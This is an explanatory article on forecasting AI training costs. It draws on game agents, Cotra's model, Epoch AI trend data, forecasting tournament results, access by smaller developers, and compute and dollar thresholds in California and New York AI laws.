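The starting cost is uncertain. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series on computing and AI forecasts, puts AlphaStar's final training run at roughly $1 million, which leaves only 6.6 halvings. But AlphaStar could not consistently beat the best professionals, so a superhuman agent would have cost more in 2019, though nobody knows how much more. If it needed ten times as much training as AlphaStar, the starting cost would be $32 million, which would require 11.7 halvings.

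| Halving time | Where it comes from | Starting at $1 million | Starting at $3.24 million | Starting at $32 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | Stratego | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| 9 months | Better methods in image recognition | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
| 10.4 months | Hernandez and Brown's rate for methods, plus cheaper hardware | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown's rate, with level rental prices | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
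| 30 months | Cheaper hardware alone | 2036 | 2040 | 2049 |

A forecaster can turn this into probabilities by giving each input a range. Suppose we are 90% sure that the starting cost was within a factor of three of $3.24 million, and 90% sure that the halving time is between 5 and 30 months, with the middle of each range more likely than the ends. The median date is then mid-2028. The date has a 50% chance of falling between late 2025 and 2032, a 90% chance of falling between 2023 and 2041, and about a 36% chance of coming before the end of 2026.

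Nearly all of the spread in forecast dates comes from uncertainty about the halving time. Knowing AlphaStar's cost exactly would narrow the 90% range by only about six months, because a threefold error in the cost adds or removes 1.6 halvings. Research into how fast training methods for similar games are improving would therefore help a forecaster more than research into AlphaStar's cost.

The formula also applies one halving time to the whole training cost, which is risky for a video game. The processors that ran AlphaStar's matches cost 110 times the $10,000 cap, and cheaper hardware alone would not bring that cost below the cap until the end of 2036. An earlier date would require fewer games or a faster version of StarCraft.

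Even a perfect cost trend predicts only when a $10,000 agent becomes feasible, not when someone will build one. If the cost fell below $10,000 in 2026 and there were a 10% chance each year that a capable team built the agent, the median wait would be another six and a half years. For the same reason, the absence of such an agent by the end of 2023 is only weak evidence against the faster halving times.

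### Cotra's model of price, spending and methods

A cap holds the budget fixed, but developers of the most advanced systems can also raise their budgets. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, included this in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, the model multiplies three quantities for each year:

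effective compute = largest budget × operations per dollar × gain from better methods

Effective compute is the number of operations a training run would have needed with 2020 methods. If the budget doubles, a dollar buys twice as many operations, and methods need half as many operations for the same result, effective compute rises eightfold. Cotra then estimated how much compute a transformative system would need from biological comparisons, such as the computation done by a human brain. The resulting forecast is the probability that a developer could afford that much compute by a given year.

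Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would then double every two to two and a half years, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra chose this share by comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

Cotra forecast that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, with a total improvement of no more than a millionfold by 2100. Cotra also explained how a 144-fold improvement might happen over the first 20 years or so. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3, chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6, and cheaper production and larger volumes a factor of 8.

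Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, which was slower than the 16-month halving time Hernandez and Brown had measured for image recognition. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but not on a transformative system that nobody has built.

With these inputs, the model gave a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050. A milestone with a cost cap depends only on the second and third quantities. Cotra's values for these imply that the cost of a fixed capability halves every 13 to 17 months, which would put the $10,000 StarCraft agent between 2029 and 2032.

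The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's 2020 model with what happened. The model was close on spending and the price of compute, but it greatly underestimated how fast training methods would improve. It assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data suggest about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 3.7-fold gain and a 243-fold gain, respectively. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

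Cotra had said that methods were the least researched part of the model. Astral Codex Ten explains the error by saying that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by the time Hernandez and Brown measured progress on it, and that methods improve faster on hard tasks. Hernandez and Brown similarly suspected that progress is faster before a capability first appears. This might apply to StarCraft too, since no agent has consistently beaten the best players. But far more people work on language models than on StarCraft, so a gain of 200% a year is probably too high for the game. Combined with cheaper hardware, a 200% gain would have given a date of 2024, while 30% gives 2030.

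Astral Codex Ten also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that the model was too confident because it used single values for the halving times instead of ranges. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. A StarCraft forecast that varied the starting cost but fixed the halving time would be too confident for the same reason.

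### Extending the growth in the largest budgets

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2012. Carey, writing for AI Impacts, calculated that if this continued, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, because cheaper hardware would offset only a little of the growth. Starting from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the cost would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in about four years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years.

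Carey argued that growth had to slow down before then. The trend could last for at most 3.5 to 10 years, and lasting 10 would require much cheaper specialised hardware. Carey also quotes a less cautious forecast from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years.

Growth in training compute slowed almost immediately. GPT-3, which OpenAI published 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, used less than twice as much compute, while a doubling every 3.5 months would have meant about 460 times as much. By the time of GPT-4, compute had grown about 125-fold, while the trend implied almost 400,000-fold. Carey's upper limit was correct, but a forecaster could infer little from it, because developers stopped following the trend long before they ran out of money.

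AlphaGo Zero was part of the problem. It was unusually large for 2017 and came at the end of OpenAI's data, so it made the trend look steeper. In later datasets, it comes near the beginning and makes growth look slower.

This happened in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). It estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, by dividing each system's training compute by the number of operations a dollar bought at the time:

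operations per dollar = peak speed per dollar × utilisation × working life of the hardware

The analysis assumed 35% utilisation and a working life of two years, and left out electricity. Across all 124 systems, the cost grew about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude). For 25 especially large systems since late 2015, it grew about 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude). Epoch AI points out that this gap could not last, since ordinary systems would soon have cost more than the large ones. It attributes much of the gap to AlphaGo Zero and an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Master, which were so expensive that later systems look less extreme.

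Epoch AI then asked when the most expensive run would pass $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. The most expensive system in the data was Google's language model Minerva, at $3.27 million. The simple calculation is

log10($233 billion ÷ $3.27 million) ÷ 0.49 ≈ 9.9 years

which gives 2032, with a 90% range of 2031 to 2036. Epoch AI's best guess was later. It replaced the starting cost with $380 million in 2025, to correct for costs that it thought the data understated, and used the slower growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. This gave 2040, with a range of 2033 to 2062.

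The most expensive training run known by July 2026 cost about $400 million in depreciation and energy. Extending the all-systems trend forward from Minerva gives about $300 million for mid-2026, which is fairly close. The trend for large systems gave only $80 million by 2030, which developers passed years early. The adjusted estimate of $380 million for 2025 was also close, but it rested partly on judgement and had a range of $55 million to $1.5 billion. These comparisons are rough because the methods of counting costs differ.

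### What the 2022 tournament expected

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. For 2024, the median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts (Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*).

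The accuracy of the $35 million forecast depends partly on what counts as the cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate depreciation and energy at $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so by that measure the forecast looked accurate at the end of 2023. At rental prices, it was already much too low. Stanford University estimated the cost of Gemini Ultra at about $192 million, according to International Business Times Singapore's *AI Inference Costs Redefine Enterprise Budgets*.

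Even with the counting method that gives lower costs, the superforecasters' median was probably nearly six times too low by the deadline. Epoch AI uses a figure of around $200 million for the main phase of GPT-4.5's training in its analysis of why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so most of that training probably took place in 2024.

The superforecasters' forecast of growth was worse. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, whereas Cottier and colleagues found that it had doubled every nine months since 2016. The superforecasters' medians also imply that the most expensive run as of mid-2026 would have cost about $40 million, a tenth of the actual figure.

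Hadshar also collected the forecasters' reasons. Several thought that costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, and that AlphaZero and Google's language model PaLM had cost about the same. Some cited Carey's calculation that costs on the old trend would soon have exceeded the budgets of even the largest companies. Others expected spending cuts at Meta and Google, or a shortage of training text. One team thought that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier that year.

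These were reasonable arguments in October 2022, when the forecasts closed. But ChatGPT came out a month later and greatly increased the money available. GPT-4 had already finished training in August 2022, which the forecasters could not have known. Cotra's model had allowed for this problem by assuming that the most expensive AI system at any time would be unreleased, and that it might cost two to eight times as much to train as the most expensive released one.

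| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $200 million in 2024 and $400 million by July 2026 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 9 months up to 2023, then about a year |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025, before rents rose |
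| Halving time of the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months for the most advanced models |

The superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra only on methods, and that comparison is inexact because their question was about image recognition. In all four rows, progress or spending since their forecasts has been faster than they expected. Putting their medians into Cotra's model moves the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090.

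The same pattern appeared in other tournament questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions with known answers. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

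Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that the median beat the rule either. Extending the trend is therefore a sensible starting point for forecasting a cost milestone. A forecaster who departs from it should have a specific reason, such as the budget limit Carey identified, and say when that reason will start to matter.

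### Billion-dollar training runs by 2027

Cottier and colleagues used the trend directly. They found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by the start of 2027 the most expensive publicly announced model would cost

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The deadline is now less than a month away, and the projection looks slightly too high. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the record cost has grown about tenfold since GPT-4, or about twofold a year. The original trend would have put the record at about $740 million by July 2026, but the actual figure is $400 million. At twofold a year, the record passes $1 billion in late 2027. This is still a good result for a forecast of this kind, since a rate of 2.0 is at the edge of the range Cottier and colleagues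 gave.

The projection may also have come true without anyone being able to confirm it. Developers of the newest models rarely publish their training compute, and Poleg's chart includes only models with cost estimates. The chart measures cost as depreciation plus energy. If we use rental prices instead, the first billion-dollar run may have happened more than a year ago.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run in its published findings, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into dollars with the same formula as for a game agent. They assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, utilisation of 15–35% for most of the training, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. With 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, Grok 4 would cost

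5 × 10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $1.1 billion

The ends of their ranges give costs from $600 million to $2.8 billion. Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 was therefore about right if the hardware is costed at rental prices, but more than double the actual cost if it is costed by depreciation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected costs to rise much faster. According to Cottier and colleagues, he said in 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year, and up to ten billion within two years. The billion-dollar prediction was too early. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs for all its released models combined. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to company comments cited by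 Epoch AI.

The second part is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this includes the cost of serving customers and of research, and final runs are only a small part of research. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of research compute at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. If half of Anthropic's spending went on research and a tenth of that on final runs, all its final runs in the quarter cost about $500 million. These figures make a single $10 billion run very unlikely.

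A forecast that total spending will reach a given amount can come true years before a forecast that a final training run will cost that much. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, while its largest training run cost perhaps $200 million.

### Newer forecasts of compute

Recent forecasts often measure training in operations (FLOP) instead of dollars, which avoids disputes over prices. Epoch AI extended current trends and estimated around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first known model above that threshold, Grok 3, came out in February 2025. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs a fifth as much as Grok 4, or at least $120 million under Denain and Wu's assumptions. One unusual system affects a count of models less than it affects a forecast of the record, so counting avoids the problem that AlphaGo Zero caused.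 The count still depends on developers publishing enough information to estimate their compute.

Growth in training compute could also slow after 2027. Epoch AI found that longer training runs had contributed about a third of this growth since 2018. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but they would then need to spend more on hardware.

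Better methods can also lower the record training cost instead of raising it. In its analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI estimates that improvements in the last phase of training let OpenAI match GPT-4.5's performance at about a tenth of the training cost. OpenAI used some of this saving to release a better model that took less compute to train. A forecaster who extends a trend in budgets assumes that developers will keep spending such savings on larger runs, which they have usually done, though not always and not immediately.

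Forecasters on Metaculus give very wide ranges for the compute used in the largest training run. In Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, the middle half of the forecasts for one date runs from about 1 million to 44 million petaflop/s-days, a factor of about 45. For a later date, it runs from 7 million to 1 billion, a factor of about 140. Such wide ranges seem justified, since both the 2018 trend and the flat forecasts of 2022 failed.

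### Surveys of when game milestones become feasible

In its surveys of researchers, AI Impacts asked about games without setting a budget. In the 2016 survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to do it and succeed within a year. The answers are therefore forecasts of what the richest developers could do. A cost forecaster can use them mainly as a lower limit on the date of a milestone, because an agent trained for $10,000 cannot become feasible before one with an unlimited budget.

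One milestone was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, reports that the median answer was a 10% chance of reaching it by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. In March 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. Grace concluded that the milestone had probably been reached, about six years before the median date.

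The result was open to some doubt. The standard set contains only 57 of several hundred Atari games, although its designers chose most of them at random. The professional testers practised each game for only about two hours, and higher human scores are easy to find online. Only about 20 researchers answered each version of the question. They gave a 10% chance of success by 2021, so about one in ten such milestones should arrive that early even if the forecasts are good.

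For StarCraft, the survey's median date was around 2022. The milestone required an agent to play from video and win half its games against the best humans. AlphaStar did neither, and Grace wrote in April 2020 that AI was close but had not met the milestone. No agent is known to have met it since. But the survey asked whether a leading laboratory could have met it within a year, and DeepMind had already stopped publishing new versions of AlphaStar. The forecast may well have been right, but scoring it requires judgement.

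The Go milestone came closest to measuring efficiency. AI had already beaten Lee Sedol by 2016, so respondents were asked when a program could beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. The median answer was in the mid-2030s. According to the survey, Lee had played roughly 50,000 games, while KataGo's 19-day run used 4.2 million, or 84 times as many. Some of KataGo's savings, such as those from shallower searches, don't reduce the number of games. Respondents expected this milestone to take more than a decade longer than StarCraft, even though a Go program that needed millions of games could be trained for less than $10,000 by 2019.

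## When does a falling price bring a capability within reach of smaller actors?

Only a few companies could have paid to train AlphaStar, but a university group, a small company or a keen amateur can spend $10,000. Pilz and colleagues compare who benefits as training gets cheaper for everyone, looking at large developers who try to advance the state of the art, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics who can spend very little. Large developers usually reach a new capability first. As the price falls, companies with moderate budgets can afford it too, and eventually so can individuals and academics (the access effect). But large developers can also get more for their money than before (the performance effect), so by then they usually have something better.

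### Three budgets and a tenfold fall in price

Suppose training a game agent to world champion level costs $100,000, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 220 Elo points, as in Connect Four and Pentago. A laboratory spends $1 million, a university group $10,000 and a hobbyist $100. The price of computing then falls tenfold, and all three train a new agent on the same budget.

| Developer | Budget | Rating against the champion, before | Rating against the champion, after | Expected score against the champion |
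|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $1 million | +220 | +440 | Rises from 78% to 93% |
| University group | $10,000 | −220 | Equal | Rises from 22% to 50% |
| Hobbyist | $100 | −660 | −440 | Rises from 2% to 7% |

The university group can now match the champion. The hobbyist's agent has improved just as much but still loses almost every game, and the price would have to fall another hundredfold before $100 was enough to match the champion. The laboratory's agent still leads the university group's by 440 points, so it should score 93% against it.

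That lead shrinks if the laboratory's agent reaches a point where it can't improve further. If perfect play were only 300 points above the champion, the agent would stop there, and another tenfold fall in price would bring the university group within 80 points of it. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Their example is software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves it very little. In a direct contest, however, even a small lead can matter a lot. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit.

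The example also holds budgets constant, but the largest budgets have grown quickly. If the laboratory raised its spending to $10 million while the price fell, its lead over the university group would grow to 660 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 98%.

Large developers are not always the first to reach a capability. University teams built the first superhuman agents for Stratego and Generals.io, each for less than $10,000. Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions like these, since some specialised systems need little computing. They estimate that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took only 10^20 FLOP to train, about a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. On H100s at $2 an hour and 50% utilisation, that would cost about $110.

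### Are games a fair guide to other AI?

Training is cheap for games because a fast simulator can produce as much experience as the program needs, and the result of each game clearly shows whether it did well. Most of the tasks people want AI to do lack both features. A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text written by people, and nobody can simulate the work of a law firm or a hospital at ten million steps per second. Programming and formal mathematics are closer to games because a computer can check the answers.

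Stratego's 500-fold fall in price is therefore a poor guide to AI in general. Even among games, prices fell much less for StarCraft, which has no fast simulator. But far more people work on language models than on any game, so language-model methods should improve faster. Evidence from language models is a better guide.

### Better methods may help large developers more

In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of language models published since 2012 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold improvement by 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where this improvement came from. It also cites Whitfill's argument that the true improvement may be about ten times smaller, because newer models were usually also larger, which makes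 it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of size.

Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had less than a twofold effect. Together with the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, they reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold. For KataGo, the total saving was much larger than the product of its separate factors. Forecasters should therefore be wary of multiplying such factors.

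They then trained both types of network at several sizes. To reach a fairly weak level of performance, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends, and adding a better way of dividing compute between the size of the network and the amount of training text, gives the following totals for 2012 to 2023:

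| Size of the training run | Gain from better methods | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | About 20-fold | 2.5 years |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 3,360-fold | 11 months |

At the smaller size, methods improved no faster than hardware. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. This would make the access effect weaker than in Pilz and colleagues' basic model, which assumes that everyone benefits equally.

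The large estimate is quite uncertain, because it extrapolates from experiments in which the biggest transformer had only 29 million parameters. On H100s at $2 an hour and 50% utilisation, 10^16 FLOP costs about one cent, while 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000. A team with $10,000 can therefore almost afford a run of the size at which the estimated gains are large. Small teams are at a more serious disadvantage with future methods. If a new method only helps in runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a small team can neither use it nor discover it.

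The measured rate of progress also depends heavily on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same improvement, called mixture of experts. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. But they are always about twice as efficient as transformers without the improvement, so the measured rate of progress is zero in that comparison. Forecasters of future costs should therefore measure progress from current methods rather than those of 2012.

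### The cost of retraining GPT-2

A direct way to measure the access effect is to train an old model again. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy compared the original cost with that of a new model that scores slightly higher on a set of 22 tests:

2019: 32 TPUs × 168 hours × $8 ≈ $43,000

2026: 8 H100s × 3.04 hours × $3 ≈ $73

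The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months. By March 2026, other contributors to the project had helped cut the time to about two hours. The largest reduction came from using a different collection of training text.

As with AlphaStar, the original cost depends on whether "TPU" means a single chip or a four-chip board. If OpenAI used 32 boards, $43,000 is correct. If it used 32 single chips, the cost was about $10,750 and has since fallen only about twofold a year.

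Cheaper hardware explains a small part of this fall in price. An H100 at $3 an hour offers about five times as much peak speed per dollar as the TPU board did. That leaves a factor of about 110 for better methods, better data and higher utilisation, or 27 if OpenAI used single chips. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of less than tenfold from changes to the transformer since 2017, so both figures are larger, even though this was a very small training run. The two results are not directly comparable, because they didn't test data or utilisation, and OpenAI had little reason to train GPT-2 as cheaply as possible. But small teams can probably save more than the laboratory tests suggest.

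Training a model to GPT-3's performance became cheaper at a similar rate. Pilz and colleagues put GPT-3's training cost at $4.6 million or more in 2020, and report that the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price two years later. The price therefore halved about every seven months.

At these rates, small developers are still many years behind the largest ones. The cost of matching the $400 million record from scratch would have to halve 8.6 times before a group with $1 million could afford it, which would take five to seven years. A group with $10,000 would have to wait nine to twelve years.

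### What a compute price leaves out

A small group that can afford the computing may still lack the staff or methods it needs. Skilled staff are often the largest expense in a cheap project. Pilz and colleagues point out that large developers can also hire the best researchers, who often find new methods first and increasingly keep them secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but published almost no such details about GPT-4.

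The price of a final training run also leaves out experiments and failed attempts. A team can skip most of this work only if it can copy a published method instead of rediscovering a secret one. Running many chips together is also difficult, and mistakes waste some of the computing the team has paid for.

Game programs can generate their own training data by self-play, but other systems may need medical records, recordings or expert answers, which can be expensive or impossible to buy. Cheaper computing does little to make such data easier to get, so a developer that controls the best data in a field could keep its lead even after training becomes cheap.

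The last requirement is access to chips. Few small teams could buy the chips used for even a cheap agent like Ataraxos, so most depend on renting them. Cloud companies raise their prices when demand is high, as they did in 2026. Some large developers avoid part of this cost by designing their own chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect these developers' internal teams to get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers.

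### Access without training

Most people who use a capability never train the model behind it. Anyone can download KataGo's networks, so a superhuman Go program costs nothing beyond the computer that runs it. The same is true of language models when their developers release the weights, the numbers a network learns in training.

Epoch AI measured how long it takes before a model that fits on one gaming GPU, which cost less than $2,500 in 2025, matches the best model of any size. It counted only models whose weights fit in the card's memory when stored with about four bits each, which allows roughly 40 billion parameters on the newest card. The average lag depends on the measure:

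| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LMArena, ratings from users' votes | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest when measured by users' votes, which fits Epoch AI's warning that developers often tune small models for particular tests. The real lag is therefore probably longer than six or seven months. Long answers also take up more of the card's memory, leaving less room for the model.

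If the model can be any size, the lag is even shorter. According to Epoch AI, the best models with released weights were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and about May 2026. Larger models need more than one gaming GPU, but a small company can rent enough hardware to run them.

These lags are much shorter than the five to seven years before a group with $1 million could train a similar model itself, because another developer has already paid for the training. The lags therefore depend on companies continuing to release their models' weights, and forecasters can infer little from them about the cost of training.

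Smaller actors can also rent a closed model. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of reaching a given test score falls about five- to tenfold a year for the most advanced models. It also notes that much of the progress in top scores has come from models that cost more to run. As with training, the newest capabilities can therefore remain expensive even as older ones get cheaper.

Control over a capability depends on how people get access to it. A company that rents out a model can monitor its use, refuse requests and cut off a customer. If it releases the weights, it can't take them back, and others can remove the safeguards. Pilz and colleagues add that models can also be stolen, especially by governments and other capable attackers. Training from scratch is slower and more expensive than any of these routes, but a group that does it doesn't depend on anyone else's decision to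 share a model.

### Counting models above a compute threshold

Governments use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a "systemic risk". The game systems all used far less than this, and even AlphaStar used only about a fiftieth as much.

Forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold show how quickly large-scale training is spreading. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total computing that developers will use for training, then divides it among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

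| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a somewhat higher median forecast of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The forecast falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if investment booms and spreads to more developers. Both forecasts use the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also leave out many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable enough to count.

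A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time because the largest training runs keep growing past it. In early 2025, 10^26 FLOP was close to the record for a training run. If the record grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's median forecast assumes, 10^26 FLOP will be only about 1% of the record three years later. Many more developers will then be able to afford a run of that size, because computing will also have become cheaper.

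Kumar and Manning therefore also consider a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the record training compute. This would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But if the record grows 4.6-fold a year, a model trained with as much compute as today's record would fall below the threshold after about 18 months, even though it would be no less capable.

A fixed threshold can miss capable models too, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's data include several examples, with capability measured by an index that combines many tests:

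| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | 10^25 and 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | Neither |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | Neither |

DeepSeek-V3.2 is far more capable than GPT-4 but used a fifth as much training compute, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation, training Kimi K2.5 would cost about $13 million, compared with $1.1 billion for Grok 4.

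This comparison exaggerates the usual rate of progress because it is between an unusually expensive model and an unusually cheap one. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but a large error in either would not change the result for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Dollar thresholds in law

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The developer would have had to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. This measure is close to replication cost, and it avoids two common disputes by ignoring private discounts and later price changes. Developers who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further)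 would have faced lower thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that developers could expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, considered the change to a cost test a severe weakening of the bill. The earlier wording would have kept the capability threshold fixed, so a model that met it would have been covered however little it cost to train. But developers would have had to predict a model's abilities before training it, and regulators would have struggled to check those predictions.

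New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a similar test, requiring both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this version closely follows a California transparency law.

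The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no training-cost test. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the New York State Senate's text. The developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law exempts universities in the state for academic research. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Senate.

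The main argument for a dollar threshold is that it protects small developers. A start-up with $5 million knows that a $100 million rule doesn't apply to it, without counting operations. The threshold also adjusts to cheaper computing. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million, so it would meet both of SB 1047's tests for coverage. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the same run will cost less than $100 million after about three years and will no longer be covered. From then on, the cost test would limit how many models the law covered. SB 1047 also raised the $100 million with inflation, and Inside Global Tech notes that the state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar one.

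The main argument against a dollar threshold is that it stops applying to a capability as training gets cheaper, just as the capability begins to spread. If a model is dangerous when it costs $200 million to train, an equally capable one is just as dangerous at $20 million, and more people can afford to train it. Whether the threshold applies also depends on the hourly price a developer uses to calculate the cost. H100 rates in 2026 ranged from about $2 to $4.50 an hour, so the same run could cost $60 million or $135 million. SB 1047 specified an average price, but let the developer make a reasonable estimate of it.

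Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that passing either one is enough, because developers can exchange one for the other. Data written by people costs a lot of money but takes no computing, while data generated by a model is cheap but takes a lot of computing. SB 1047's rule required passing both thresholds, so a developer could avoid it by staying below either one. They also recommend updating the thresholds, perhaps every three to six months.

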